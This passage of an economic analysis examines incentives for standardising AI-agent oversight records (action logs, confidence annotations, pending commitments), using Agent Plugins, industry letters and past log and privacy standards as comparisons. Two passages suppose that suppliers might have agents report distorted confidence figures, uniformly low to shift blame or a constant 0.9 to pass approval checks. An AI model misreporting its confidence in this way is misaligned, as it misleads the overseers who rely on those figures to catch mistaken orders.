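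A July 2026 letter defending open-weight models, which users can download and customise, gives a first test of this idea. Fortune (2026) reported that the chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft shared the letter. The State of AI explained Nvidia's support by its chip sales, because thousands of companies running their own models would need more chips than five companies serving everyone. It also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to closed models, had not signed.

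OpenAI signed later, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), so the theory doesn't fit neatly. Signing a letter takes little effort, so neither the signature nor its delay is strong evidence. The features companies build into their products are more informative.

Nvidia has also released NOOA, a research framework that StorageReview describes as a way to make agents easier to trace and audit. A chip maker benefits if worries about oversight no longer hold back sales of agents. The same reasoning applies to AMD and Intel, which support TRACE, a format whose signed records require suitable chips. Free oversight tools may well come from companies like these, which make money from what agents run on.

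### What Agent Plugins opened and what it left closed

Agent Plugins 1.0, published on 6 August 2026, is a common format for packaging two kinds of extension: MCP servers and Agent Skills (folders of instructions and scripts). According to Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins*, the company proposed the format and refined it with Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Google joined as a maintainer on the same day and began adding support to its products (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026, *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*).

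Agent Plugins addressed duplicated work. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) explains that an extension could already run in several companies' applications, but its author had to maintain a separate description file for each. The software company Upstash had four plugins for a single server, according to Gules's *Agent Plugins Explained*. Extensions complement the applications that run agents, so the makers of those applications had good reason to remove the duplication.

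*From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) lists what each application still controls, including marketplaces, updates, permissions, approval steps and checks on who published a plugin. Overseers need to see permissions and approvals, among other things. Someone overseeing agents in three applications would still have three systems for deciding, for example, whether an agent may spend €40,000.

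Version 1.0 also leaves out hooks, which are small programs that an application runs at set points in an agent's work. A monitoring company could use a hook to record every tool call or block one, but it has to write a different hook for each application.

Kirschner's explanation is that hooks and similar features do not yet have consistent meanings or security rules across applications. This is a reasonable ground for waiting, because formats already use the word "completed" to mean different things. Kirschner adds that new features should start with a concrete need across applications and evidence that their makers will support the same meaning. So anyone who wants a common approval record would have to find several application makers willing to build it.

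The Next Web's *OpenAI and four rivals just agreed on one standard for AI agents* says that a shared package could let a small developer reach every major agent at once, but could also entrench the few applications that already have the users. The article quotes the developer Dax Raad, who called it "a thin standard" and expected the useful parts to end up in each application's own extensions.

Anthropic was missing, although it had created both Agent Skills and MCP. According to Crosley's *Agent Plugins 1.0*, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, kept a separate plugin format. No single description file worked everywhere in August, so the open-source project Apache Magpie ships two kinds. Forkast noted that Google made plugins, but none of its applications were yet listed as able to load them.

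Anthropic might be in the same position as supplier A when A is far ahead, with little to gain from sharing its audience of plugin authors. But the stakes look low, because the skills and servers inside a plugin already work in other companies' applications. The new description file needs only two fields, so an author can add it in minutes.

### What the Interoperable Context letter leaves out

Interoperable Context (2026), another letter, dated 7 December, is clearer about what its signatories chose to share. Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Notion, which makes software for shared documents, committed to supporting common formats for the information that agents work with, such as knowledge bases, plugins, skills, instructions, and documents that one agent creates and another can use.

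However, they consider it reasonable for past conversations, memories, personal settings and "other internal states" to stay inside one agent or platform, and they accept that suppliers may have secrets to protect about their models and systems.

Notion started the effort to make AI agents' data interoperable, according to *英伟达、微软、OpenAI 宣布结盟以推动AI智能体数据互通* (杨, 2026), a Chinese article that relays Bloomberg's report. Notion's founder, Ivan Zhao, said that agents had produced more of the company's new data in the previous month than people had. He also said that nobody yet had an effective way to make memories, skills and plugins interoperable. Charles Lamanna, who runs Microsoft's agent business, said that customers do not always notice the workplace data that agents generate.

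Anthropic, Google and Amazon were not among the four companies, but their absence does not show that they oppose common formats. Anthropic created two of the four standards listed in the letter as foundations, and it belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now runs MCP. The letter was also new, and it included an invitation for other companies to join.

The four companies' interests mostly fit the theory about complements. Nvidia sells chips whichever agent a customer chooses. Notion holds documents, which become more useful if every agent can read them. Microsoft sells office software and hosts other companies' models. OpenAI's interest is harder to explain, because portable skills make it easier for customers to leave its agents as well as to switch to them. It may expect to win more customers than it loses. Customers who leave may also be unable to take the memories that its agents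 have built up about them.

Estadão's *Nvidia, OpenAI e Microsoft se unem para conectar agentes de IA* describes the exclusions as a way to protect privacy and important project data. This is a serious reason, since an employee may have told an agent about an illness, and the employer should not receive that information just because it changed suppliers. An agent's memory can also contain facts about people who never used the agent.

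A common format does not oblige anyone to share. Two hospitals can store X-rays in the same format without showing them to each other. Privacy is a reason to control who reads an agent's memory, but lock-in, rather than privacy, explains why a customer would be unable to move its own records in a form that another agent can read.

Suppose the furniture maker would need 30 hours to rewrite its instructions for a new timber agent and 70 hours to correct the agent while it learned the company's habits. At €50 an hour, switching would cost €5,000. Portable instructions would remove the rewriting and reduce the cost to €3,500. The current supplier could still charge up to €3,500 more in total than an equally good rival before the furniture maker had a reason to leave.

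Both explanations may be true, and the letter alone is not enough to tell them apart. It would help to know whether the signatories let business customers export memories and histories in a documented format, with controls for personal data. If they refuse even when everyone concerned agrees to the export, privacy is probably not the main reason. Some people already want a common format for this layer, and in June W3C's *Call for Participation in AI Agent Memory Interoperability Community Group* (2026) announced a group that would write an open specification for agent memory that works across suppliers.

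The letter does not mention oversight records, but its exclusions could cover much of their content. For example, a session log like the one Birkholz and colleagues propose is close to a conversation history. An uncertainty annotation describes part of a model's internal state, and an unfinished order may exist only in an agent's memory.

The gap would matter if the furniture maker changed its timber agent at 9:00 on Wednesday. The new agent could receive the list of approved merchants and the instructions for choosing oak, but it might not be told that the old agent had ordered €40,000 of boards, or that the company had seven hours left to cancel.

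### What disclosure costs a supplier

A supplier's most valuable secret may be how its agent reasons. A rival can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation, and may need only a small number of them. In January 2025 a team led by Niklas Muennighoff trained an open-weight model on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from a Google model, which roughly doubled the open-weight model's score on a hard mathematics contest. When OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

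An action log does not need to include the agent's reasoning, which is not among the eight things the overseer needs to reconstruct the timber order. A supplier could therefore provide a complete log and withhold the reasoning, although the overseer would then find it harder to work out why the agent chose that merchant. Alternatively, the supplier could store the reasoning and release it only for an investigation.

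Even if the logs leave out an agent's reasoning, a rival can learn how a good agent does its job from thousands of logged actions. Suppliers can forbid customers from training competing models on the logs, but they may not find out if a customer does it anyway.

Logs can expose commercial details too. If each entry includes the model's name and version, a customer can see when the supplier moves routine work to a cheaper model without lowering the price. The customer may also not want a monitoring company to hold its own secrets, such as what it pays for oak.

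Courts can demand records that a company kept for other purposes. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. In November the judge ordered it to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations. Most of the people who had written them had nothing to do with the case. A lawyer or an investigator could ask for agents' action logs in the same way, and these might contain payments and customers' names.

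Storage is a much smaller cost. Suppose the furniture maker's agents take 10,000 actions a day, a high estimate, and each record takes up 5 kilobytes. A year of records comes to about 18 gigabytes. At a typical cloud price of €0.02 per gigabyte per month, keeping them for another year costs less than €5. Also keeping everything the agents read, at 500 kilobytes per action, would cost about €440. Searchable storage in a monitoring service can cost far more, but a company could put only the recent or important records there.

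So the main costs come from what other people could do with the records, not from storing them or writing the software.

### What a supplier gets in return

The most direct reward is sales. If adding a usable log costs €500,000 and one large bank will not sign a contract without it, a contract that brings in €600,000 of profit covers the cost. Whether this leads to a common format depends on what the bank asks for. A large customer can get the supplier to build a private export for its own systems, which gives it less reason to care about a standard. The furniture maker can't negotiate such a deal, so it would benefit more from a standard.

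Records can also show that a company took proper care. A log might show that the invoice agent checked the merchant's bank details before paying and that a person approved the amount. But it could also show that the person approved 300 payments in ten minutes, which would suggest that they barely reviewed each one.

A log can move the blame to the right party. Suppose a supplier and its customers have 100 disputes over orders of €40,000. Without good records they split every loss, so the supplier pays €2 million. With good records, whoever was at fault pays the whole loss:

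| Share of disputes in which the supplier was at fault | Supplier pays without records | Supplier pays with records |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | €2.0 million | €0.8 million |
| 50% | €2.0 million | €2.0 million |
| 70% | €2.0 million | €2.8 million |

Careful suppliers gain and careless ones lose, but contracts weaken both effects. A supplier that has limited its liability to a few months' fees has little money at stake in a dispute.

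Uncertainty annotations give suppliers an incentive to misreport confidence. If the timber agent's order was a mistake, a reported confidence of 0.9 lets the customer say that the supplier misled it, while 0.4 lets the supplier say that it gave a warning. A supplier worried about lawsuits might therefore make its agents report low confidence on everything, even though its sales department would like them to report high confidence. Comparing the figures with outcomes would reveal either distortion, which is another reason to include outcomes in the format.

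A large supplier may also welcome a standard because compliance is expensive. If compliance costs €300,000 regardless of size, that is 0.03% of revenue for a company with sales of €1 billion and 10% for one with sales of €3 million. The large company can absorb the cost and may pick up customers from smaller rivals that can't. Its support for a demanding standard is therefore not proof that the standard is good for customers. One check is whether the company also supports free software and simple tests that would make compliance cheaper for everyone.

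### Who gains from each record

**Model developers** have the most to disclose, so their support for a standard depends heavily on which records it covers. They can share basic action logs at little risk. They are likely to resist common uncertainty annotations unless they expect to compare well with their rivals. Listing pending commitments would reduce mistaken orders, but a complete list of unfinished work would also help a customer hand that work to another supplier's agent.

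**Cloud platforms** such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computers, host other companies' models and sell their own agents. More logging would let them sell more storage and monitoring, and common records would let a platform offer one control panel for agents from many suppliers. A platform would gain less if the same records worked equally well on a competitor's cloud. It may therefore accept a common format for records but keep its own formats for approval rules and dashboards. Agent Plugins made a similar division between shared and company-specific parts.

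**Monitoring vendors** sell software that collects and displays records. A common format would spare them from writing an adapter for each agent, but a large vendor that has already written its adapters would lose its head start over new competitors. Vendors that charge by the amount of data also gain from detailed logs. Monitoring vendors would gain most from a common format for incoming records and a proprietary one for saved searches, alerts and old data, which make it hard for a customer to leave.

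**Small developers** can use a common format to sell one specialised agent to a company that buys the rest from a large supplier. Their main problems are the fixed cost and the lack of outcomes to support their confidence figures. **Open-weight developers** publish a model that other companies run, so they have few secrets left to protect, but they cannot log actions on those companies' computers. A rule that made them responsible for those logs would be very hard to follow. If the rule applied to whoever ran the agent, the developers could help by publishing free logging software with the model.

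**Business customers** gain from all three records, since they pay for mistaken orders and for the hours people spend checking. They also take on new duties. A company that ignores a warning about a €40,000 order is in a worse legal position than one that never received the warning. Employees may object if the agents' logs also show how staff spend their day.

**Insurers** need comparable records to set a price. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one order out of 10,000, then 20,000 orders will contain about two, too few to estimate the rate reliably. Two million orders from similar agents would contain about 200, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 14%. Insurers could also use records of pending commitments to see how much money is at risk at any moment. Five open orders of €40,000 put €200,000 at risk, even if each one is within the agent's spending limit.

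Insurers could make good logs a condition of cover, as many cyber insurers have done with multi-factor login. They could also refuse to cover the risk, in which case they would have no need for the logs. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

| Party | Action log | Uncertainty annotation | Pending commitment |
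|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Gain sales and a defence in disputes, risk exposing methods | The best calibrated gain, the others lose | Fewer mistaken orders, but customers can leave more easily |
| Cloud platforms | Gain storage and monitoring sales, lose some lock-in | Small gain as hosts, mixed if they sell their own agents | Gain a way to manage agents from many suppliers |
| Monitoring vendors | Need fewer adapters, but large vendors lose a head start | Gain a new service, checking calibration | Gain a new service, warning of deadlines |
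| Small developers | Gain access to customers with mixed suppliers, pay a larger share of revenue | Can prove quality without a famous name, if they have enough outcomes | Gain if large suppliers link to their agents |
| Open-weight developers | Little to hide, but depend on whoever runs the model | Outsiders can test the model anyway | Depend on whoever runs the model |
| Business customers | Gain control and evidence, take on privacy duties | Save checking time, but must act on warnings | Gain time to cancel and an easier change of supplier |
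| Insurers | Can establish fault | Can estimate how often losses occur, if outcomes are included | Can see how much money is at risk |

The basic action log has the widest support, because every party except the open-weight developers benefits from it directly, and even they lose little. The gains and costs of the other two records are shared less evenly. Customers and insurers gain most from common uncertainty annotations, but model developers have to produce them. The supplier bears the cost of recording deadlines for pending commitments, while much of the benefit goes to the customer, who may use the record to switch to another supplier.

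Large customers and insurers have the money to change this by putting the same short list of fields into their contracts. A supplier that added the fields for one bank could then sell them to the next. If each bank wrote its own list, suppliers would earn the same fees for private exports, and the furniture maker would still have three formats to read.

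## Checking the forecast against voluntary disclosure and log standards

The companies' incentives suggest that basic action logs will spread with little outside pressure, common uncertainty annotations will have difficulty spreading, and pending commitments will fall somewhere in between. This rough forecast is based on incentives, so it needs checking against standards that have already succeeded or failed.

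### Choosing fair comparisons

Famous standards such as the barcode are the obvious comparisons, but people remember them because they succeeded. Suppose that 10 formats succeeded and 40 failed, and that a large company backed 9 of the successes and 36 of the failures. Backing makes no difference in this example, because 90% of each group had it. But someone who studied only the successes might conclude that backing caused them.

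A useful comparison also has to match on who bears the burden of producing the record, who benefits from it, and whether anyone can check that it is true. The subject matters much less. A website's privacy label is comparable to an agent's confidence figure because both require a company to disclose something awkward about itself, mainly for other people's benefit, and readers can't see inside the company's systems to check it. A barcode is a poor match, because a cashier notices at once if it doesn't scan.

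Six standards match at least one of the agent records reasonably well. P3P, Do Not Track and Common Event Expression failed, while syslog, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework and OpenTelemetry spread. FIPA's message format, which is not among the six, also failed. These cases can show whether companies in a similar position did what their incentives suggested, but a hand-picked sample of six can't give a success rate.

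### P3P and the false privacy codes

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was a format for publishing a website's privacy policy so that software could read it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published it in 2002 as part of the industry's attempt to regulate itself. Users would set their privacy preferences once, and the browser would compare them with each site's policy.

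A full P3P policy was a structured file. A site could also send a compact policy, a row of short codes, whenever it set a cookie, which is a small piece of data that lets the site recognise the same browser later. Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, explain what Internet Explorer did by default when an outside company, such as an advertising network, tried to set a cookie:

1. If the cookie came without a compact policy, the browser rejected it.
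2. If the codes showed that the company collected personal information without offering a choice, the browser also rejected it.
3. Otherwise, the browser accepted it.

A company therefore needed a compact policy to keep its cookies working, but the policy did not have to be true. Internet Explorer checked only for unacceptable combinations of codes, ignoring codes that did not exist and never checking for missing ones. Amazon's entire policy was the invented code "AMZN", and in 2009 Facebook's was "HONK".

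The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, collected compact policies from 33,139 websites in August 2010 and found errors in 11,176 of them, or 34%. Of the 100 most visited sites, 48 had a compact policy, and 21 of those policies had errors. Some companies repeated one mistake across thousands of sites, so the error rate fell to 24% when the researchers counted each domain once. But their software could detect only invalid, missing or contradictory codes, so a policy could pass every check and still be false. Internet Explorer would have accepted about 98% of the faulty policies.

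Some of the errors were typing mistakes, but the researchers attribute most to administrators who wanted to get past the cookie filter. Microsoft's own support site recommended the policy "CAO PSA OUR" as a fix for a technical problem, although it lacks the required codes for what data a site collects and how long the data is kept. The study found this policy 2,756 times. Another policy, from a blog run by the publisher O'Reilly, passed every automated check and appeared 4,360 times. Of the 30 sites using it that the researchers examined, only 15 had a human-readable privacy policy, and none of those policies matched the codes.

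Outside checks did not help much. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, had approved 391 sites with compact policies, and 34% of those policies had errors, the same share as in the whole sample. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding. By 2010, the US Federal Trade Commission had not acted against anyone for a false one.

Critics mentioned in *P3P Deployment* had warned that the format was hard to implement, lacked enforcement and would never have enough adopters. They were right about enforcement but only partly right about adoption. By 2010, nearly half of the most popular sites sent compact policies, though the information in them was often worthless.

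P3P most resembles the uncertainty annotation, and it suggests a danger the forecast missed, that suppliers could report meaningless confidence figures. Suppose the furniture maker's software approves any order with a confidence of at least 0.8 and holds back any order without a figure. A supplier whose customers complain about delays can avoid them by reporting 0.9 every time. This would be worse than an empty field, because the overseer's screen would look complete.

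Misleading confidence figures should be easier to detect than misleading privacy policies. A visitor to a website could not find out what the company did with the data, but the furniture maker usually learns whether an order was a mistake, and counting the mistakes would expose a confidence figure that was always 0.9. Leon and colleagues also expected that companies would have corrected their errors if Internet Explorer had rejected faulty policies, although errors that are harder to detect might have increased. An overseer's software could similarly refuse any confidence figure that came without a method and a track record.

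### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was much simpler than P3P. A user switched on one setting, and the browser added a short signal to every page request, asking the site not to track them. Microsoft and Apple added it to their browsers in spring 2011 and Google in November 2012, according to the technology news site LWN. In September 2011, W3C formed a working group to define Do Not Track. W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) reports that all the major browsers came to support the signal.

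Sending the signal cost browser makers very little, but obeying it could cost websites money. Suppose a news site serves a million pages a month and earns €5 per thousand pages from advertisements based on tracking, but only €2 from ordinary ones. If a fifth of requests carry the signal, honouring it costs the site €600 a month. The site would lose about the same amount if all its competitors honoured the signal too, so the problem was more a lack of private benefit than a lack of coordination.

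People also disagreed about whether "do not track" meant that a site should stop collecting data about the user or only stop using the data to choose advertisements. Twitter and Pinterest promised to honour the signal, but *The End of Do Not Track* points out that without a standard they were deciding for themselves which tracking to stop. W3C addressed this in a separate document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope*, by Doty, West and colleagues (2019), while the document defining the signal was largely complete by 2013.

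Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reports that the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, walked out of the working group, and that Peter Swire, one of the group's chairs, left in the same month. Members then voted on whether to continue. A Microsoft lawyer argued that they should, because the company's customers expected strong privacy protection. Two of the group's three chairs at the time also supported continuing, but said they would prefer to finish a Do Not Track tool first and return to the other issues later, according to Consumer Watchdog.

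W3C closed the group in January 2019. The final version of its *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* gives the reason as too little deployment and no sign of planned support. A Baycloud blog post, *The IABEU's Consent & Transparency Framework fails to meet increasing demand*, blames publishers and advertising companies for refusing to respect the signal, and browser makers for doing little about a related feature for recording consent. Apple removed the setting from Safari a month after the group closed. The University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) explains that by then the signal could make its users easier to track, because an unusual browser setting helps trackers tell one person from another.

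Major browsers added Do Not Track, but most websites ignored it, so counting browsers would have overstated its success. Similarly, the number of overseers' screens with a "cancel" button would be a poor measure of how many agents stop when someone presses it.

The Do Not Track button is the closest comparison to an agent record. Cancelling a pending commitment also means sending a request that is easy to make but may lose the recipient money, such as a merchant with €40,000 of timber to sell. But the merchant has agreed to cancellation terms in a contract, and the furniture maker can see from its bank account whether the payment went out. Website visitors had neither advantage. Requests to cancel the parts of a commitment that a contract covers should therefore be honoured more often than Do Not Track requests were, though an agent's informal promise to send a report has no such protection.

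### Syslog and Common Event Expression

Syslog lets computers send short messages about events to a central log. It began in Berkeley's version of Unix, and other systems copied it because administrators found it useful. People had used it for many years by August 2001, when *The BSD syslog Protocol* (Lonvick, 2001) gave the first official description of how existing software behaved. That document did not set a standard, but a later standard replaced it.

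A syslog message from the timber agent's server might look like this:

`Dec  1 16:00:00 orders timber-agent: order accepted`

A syslog message contains the time, the name of the machine and some text. The time doesn't include the year, and each programmer can write the text differently. The sending computer doesn't need a reply. BMC's *RFC 3164*, a page in a software company's manual, attributes syslog's survival to this simplicity.

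Syslog shows that a log format can spread if it takes little effort to adopt and is useful right away. An administrator who collected messages from just two machines benefited immediately, whatever other companies did. Syslog resembles the most basic part of an action log, which delivers records to the overseer's screen in time order. The contents differ, though, because syslog messages are free-form, like log messages in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A message can read "order accepted" and omit the price and the deadline for cancelling.

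Common Event Expression, or CEE, was an attempt to fix this. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, wanted a common language for events so that every product would describe a login, for example, in the same way. According to MITRE's page *Common Event Expression*, the project ended because its government funder moved the money to other priorities. MITRE stopped all work and did not expect the funding to return. It offered the specifications and the rights to any organisation that would continue in the same spirit, and the offer was still open when MITRE last updated the page in November 2014.

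So the direct cause was a budget decision, and CEE's failure is not evidence that its design was bad. But the unanswered offer suggests that companies didn't expect to profit from a common event language, since any company that did could have taken over years of work for free. In its notice, MITRE also pointed readers to two other active logging projects, and it had been developing CybOX, another format that covered event logs, since 2011. With several unfinished formats available, a software company could reasonably wait before adopting one.

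CEE resembles the action log in that suppliers must change their software to use common field names, while much of the benefit goes to whoever reads the logs. The likeness is weaker for agents that handle money, because their customers have a more urgent reason to ask for usable records. The lesson of CEE for anyone who wants to fund a common format for agent records is that a subsidy can get suppliers to start adopting it, but has to last until enough of them have done so for the rest to follow without one.

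### The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework

In August 2022, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the log-analysis company Splunk announced a new attempt at the same task, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which gives security products common names for events and their details. It built on work by Symantec, and its founders included security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

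These companies had a practical reason to cooperate. A security team might want to know that an employee logged in from San Francisco at 10:00 and opened a file from New York at 10:02. VentureBeat's *OCSF explained* uses this example to show why separate formats are a burden. The two events come from different products, so someone has to translate them before software can spot the conflict. Without a shared format, companies that sell analysis tools would write and maintain many of these translations.

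The number of organisations contributing to OCSF rose more than eightfold in the first year, according to Splunk's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) Takes Flight with v1.0 Schema Release*. By August 2024 it had more than 200 organisations and 800 individual contributors. It joined the Linux Foundation that November, as Bly (2024) reports in *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) Joins the Linux Foundation*. In March 2026, AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reported more than 1,280 contributors but still about 200 organisations, so growth since 2024 has come mostly from more individuals contributing rather than more organisations joining.

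These figures count people who help write OCSF, and nobody has published a count of the companies that rely on it. The list of products that support it is better evidence of adoption. Amazon Security Lake stores logs in OCSF, Splunk's tools can translate data into it, and CrowdStrike's products can both supply and read it. Many products, though, keep their own format internally and convert records on export. Conversion is enough for a security team that wants to see its records on one screen, but it carries the same risks as any adapter.

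OCSF has moved more slowly towards formal approval. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology, has listed a related project since September 2019 (ITU, *Vendor agnostic security data schemas for integrated cyber defence solutions*, 2019). AWS expected ratification by June 2026, but the draft is not among the texts approved or put forward for approval at that month's meeting (ITU, *Executive Summary*, 2026). In August, Russia submitted a paper, *Critical issues in the new draft Recommendation ITU-T X.icd-schemas* (Russian Federation, 2026). The next day, the United Kingdom, Amazon and Cisco proposed a tenth revision, partly to repair the list of event types (ITU, 2026). Vendors have shipped products that use OCSF despite the delay.

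CEE and OCSF had nearly the same purpose, but OCSF did better. The main reason is probably that OCSF's founders sold products that needed the data, while CEE depended on one government sponsor. OCSF also arrived when more companies were moving their logs into shared cloud storage, which made a common format more valuable.

OCSF is the closest match for an action log with common field names, and it already covers some AI activity. Versions released in 2025 help investigators trace an AI assistant's tool calls step by step. Version 1.8.0, from March 2026, added fields for the model, the role of each message and the number of tokens used. AWS's summary of that version includes no confidence figures or cancellation deadlines. The comparison is also limited because a security team wants to detect intruders, whereas the furniture maker's overseer often wants to find mistakes by a supplier's own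 product, which the supplier has less reason to make easy to see.

### How two rivals became OpenTelemetry

In a rare move, the backers of two competing standards, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, agreed to retire both in favour of OpenTelemetry. Both older standards dealt with tracing, which follows one request through all the programs that handle it. OpenTracing, co-created by Ben Sigelman of the monitoring company LightStep, was deliberately small and covered only tracing. OpenCensus came from Google, with help from Microsoft, and also covered measurements of system performance.

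Sigelman and McLean (2019) write in *A brief history of OpenTelemetry (So Far)* that the biggest problem with OpenTracing and OpenCensus was that there were two projects instead of one. Sigelman told The Register (*Team OpenCensus or OpenTracing?*, 2019) that some developers found the choice so confusing that they adopted neither. This is an example of excess inertia, since each developer was waiting to see which project would win.

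Users asked for a single project, but supporters of the two projects had been quarrelling on Twitter, and Sigelman recalls in Heavybit's *Ep. #3, OpenTelemetry with Ben Sigelman of LightStep* that cooperation had become hard to imagine. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a part of the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source projects, brought the two sides together in San Francisco, where he says they acknowledged that they had almost exactly the same goals.

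The deal they reached in 2019 dealt with several of the obstacles that keep companies apart:

- The leaders of both projects would run the new one, so neither side had to surrender to the other.
- Both old projects would close, so the new one would not become a third competitor.
- Software bridges would let existing users move gradually, and the old projects would get two more years of support.

A founder wrote in ITOps Times that the leaders also accepted that the merger would set their work back by a year. They planned to freeze the old projects by the end of 2019, but most of the OpenCensus code stayed open to changes until July 2023, according to OpenTelemetry's *Sunsetting OpenCensus* (2023).

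Monitoring companies probably needed a financial incentive as well as goodwill to cooperate, and they had one because each was paying to collect data from the same software. Sigelman estimated that every programming language has 50 to 100 commonly used frameworks, which are ready-made foundations for programs, and a monitoring company needs code for each one. If ten companies each support five languages with 50 frameworks per language, they must maintain 10 × 5 × 50 = 2,500 pieces of code in total, but only 250 if they share the work. Datadog donated code it had written for its own product, and New Relic planned to replace its own data-collection software with OpenTelemetry.

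These companies gave up something that had once set them apart but kept the analysis, which customers paid most for. They now compete on what they do with data that everybody has, as a maintainer from the monitoring company Dash0 put it in CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026). OpenTelemetry reached graduation, CNCF's highest level of maturity, in May 2026. By then, more than 12,000 people from over 2,800 companies had contributed to it. Its JavaScript package had 1.36 billion downloads in a year, although automated systems inflate that number, as they do for MCP. Its named users include Bloomberg, Capital One and Anthropic.

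OpenTelemetry strongly supports the forecast for the basic action log, because suppliers of agents also need to find faults and gain by sharing the cost. It is much weaker evidence about whether logs will include the principal, the authority and the full arguments of an action. A company that monitors its own website can decide what to collect, but the furniture maker depends on its suppliers to record what their agents do. Those suppliers may be reluctant to record details that could be used against them in a lawsuit, a risk that seldom arises with a record of a slow web page.

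A similar merger could happen with agent records. The two IETF drafts that fill each other's gaps, the conversation format and the auditing architecture, share an author, so they should be easier to combine than OpenTracing and OpenCensus were. But no large group of frustrated users is demanding that they be combined.

### Who paid, and how long it took

| Standard | Who paid | Who benefited | Time | Main cause of the result | Closest agent record |
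|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3P | Websites | Visitors, in theory | Published in 2002, 34% of compact policies faulty in 2010 | False policies worked as well as true ones | Uncertainty annotation |
| Do Not Track | Websites and advertisers, through lost revenue | Visitors | Working group from 2011 to 2019 | Obeying cost money and brought nothing back | Cancelling a pending commitment |
| Syslog | Makers of operating systems and equipment, very little | Administrators | Many years of use before 2001 | Cheap, and useful to a single adopter | Action log, transport only |
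| CEE | A US government body | Security teams | Closed by November 2014 | The sponsor left and nobody replaced it | Action log, field names |
| OCSF | Security vendors | The same vendors and their customers | Two years to 200 organisations | Vendors needed each other's data | Action log, field names |
| OpenTelemetry | Monitoring vendors and other contributors | The same vendors and their customers | Three years to the merger, seven more to graduation | Shared costs and a brokered merger | Basic action log |

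The dates give a rough idea of how long common log fields for agents might take. OpenTelemetry began work on its generative AI field names in April 2024. At OCSF's pace, they would have had broad support by spring 2026, but they were still unfinished that August. If they take as long as OpenTelemetry itself, which graduated seven years after joint work on it began, they would be mature in 2031. That is probably too pessimistic, because companies used OpenTelemetry widely before it graduated and the new fields can run on software those companies already have.

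None of the six closely matches the links between pending commitments, which benefit two suppliers only if both act. Tracing comes nearest, because every program along the way has to pass on the same identifier. In Grafana Labs' *The evolution of OpenTelemetry* (2026), OpenTelemetry co-founder Ted Young explains that tracing spread slowly for this reason. A team could measure its own part of a system and benefit immediately, but tracing became worthwhile only once it covered all the services involved. Companies also feared having to redo the work if they changed vendors.

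OpenTelemetry removed the second obstacle. Very large companies such as Google could overcome the first because one engineering organisation controlled most of the programs. The furniture maker can require its own staff to pass on an order number, but it cannot require the same of the two suppliers whose agents bought the timber and scheduled the payment.

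## Choosing a standards body: speed, voting rules and control

Two suppliers could agree on a shared order number in one meeting, but competitors need a forum to negotiate a field that every supplier will use. Several organisations provide such a forum, and they differ in who may take part, how they settle disagreements and how much their approval matters.

### Talking first or shipping first

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways of settling on a standard. In a committee, companies negotiate before anyone commits to a technology. In a market, one company commits, for example by shipping a product, and the others may follow.

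Suppose two suppliers each prefer their own log format but would rather share the other's than stay incompatible. In the market, each has a 50% chance of shipping its format in any month. If only one ships, the other follows. If both ship in the same month, which happens in a third of such contests, they are stuck with two formats. In a committee, they meet monthly, and each has a 50% chance of giving way at any meeting. They settle when exactly one gives way, so they always agree eventually, but this takes two months on average, compared with 1.3 months for the market contest to end.

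Farrell and Saloner find that committees are slower but more likely to achieve coordination, and that they do better overall even after allowing for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which companies negotiate but any of them may ship without waiting for agreement, does better still, presumably because an impatient company can end a deadlock.

### The price of holding out

Most standards bodies require consensus, which lets a determined minority delay a decision. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model this as a war of attrition. Two companies each propose a standard, and neither gains anything until one gives up. Each knows the quality of its own proposal, q, but not its rival's. The winner then receives W times the quality of the chosen proposal, and the loser receives L times that quality. Their vested interest is:

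`v = (W − L) / L`

If the winner gets twice as much as the loser, v is 1. A company with a better proposal has more to gain from waiting, so the better proposal wins. The company with the worse one gives up at time:

`t(q) = (v / r) × [log μ − log K(q)]`

Here r is the discount rate, μ is the average quality, and K(q) is the part of that average contributed by proposals at least as good as q. If qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, K(q)/μ is 1 − q². With r at 10% a year and v equal to 1, a company with a proposal of quality 0.5 holds out for 2.9 years, and halving v would halve that wait.

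The companies could avoid the delay by tossing a coin, but they might then pick the worse proposal. For the same spread of qualities, the model gives these averages for the quality of the chosen standard, after discounting for delay:

| Winner's gain compared with the loser's | Holding out | Tossing a coin at once |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Twice as large | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Three times as large | 0.46 | 0.50 |

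So holding out is worthwhile only when companies don't care too much whose proposal wins. Farrell and Simcoe show that a neutral participant who can break a deadlock can improve on both methods, even without knowing which proposal is better. Rules that reduce the winner's advantage, such as limits on patent fees, also shorten the delay.

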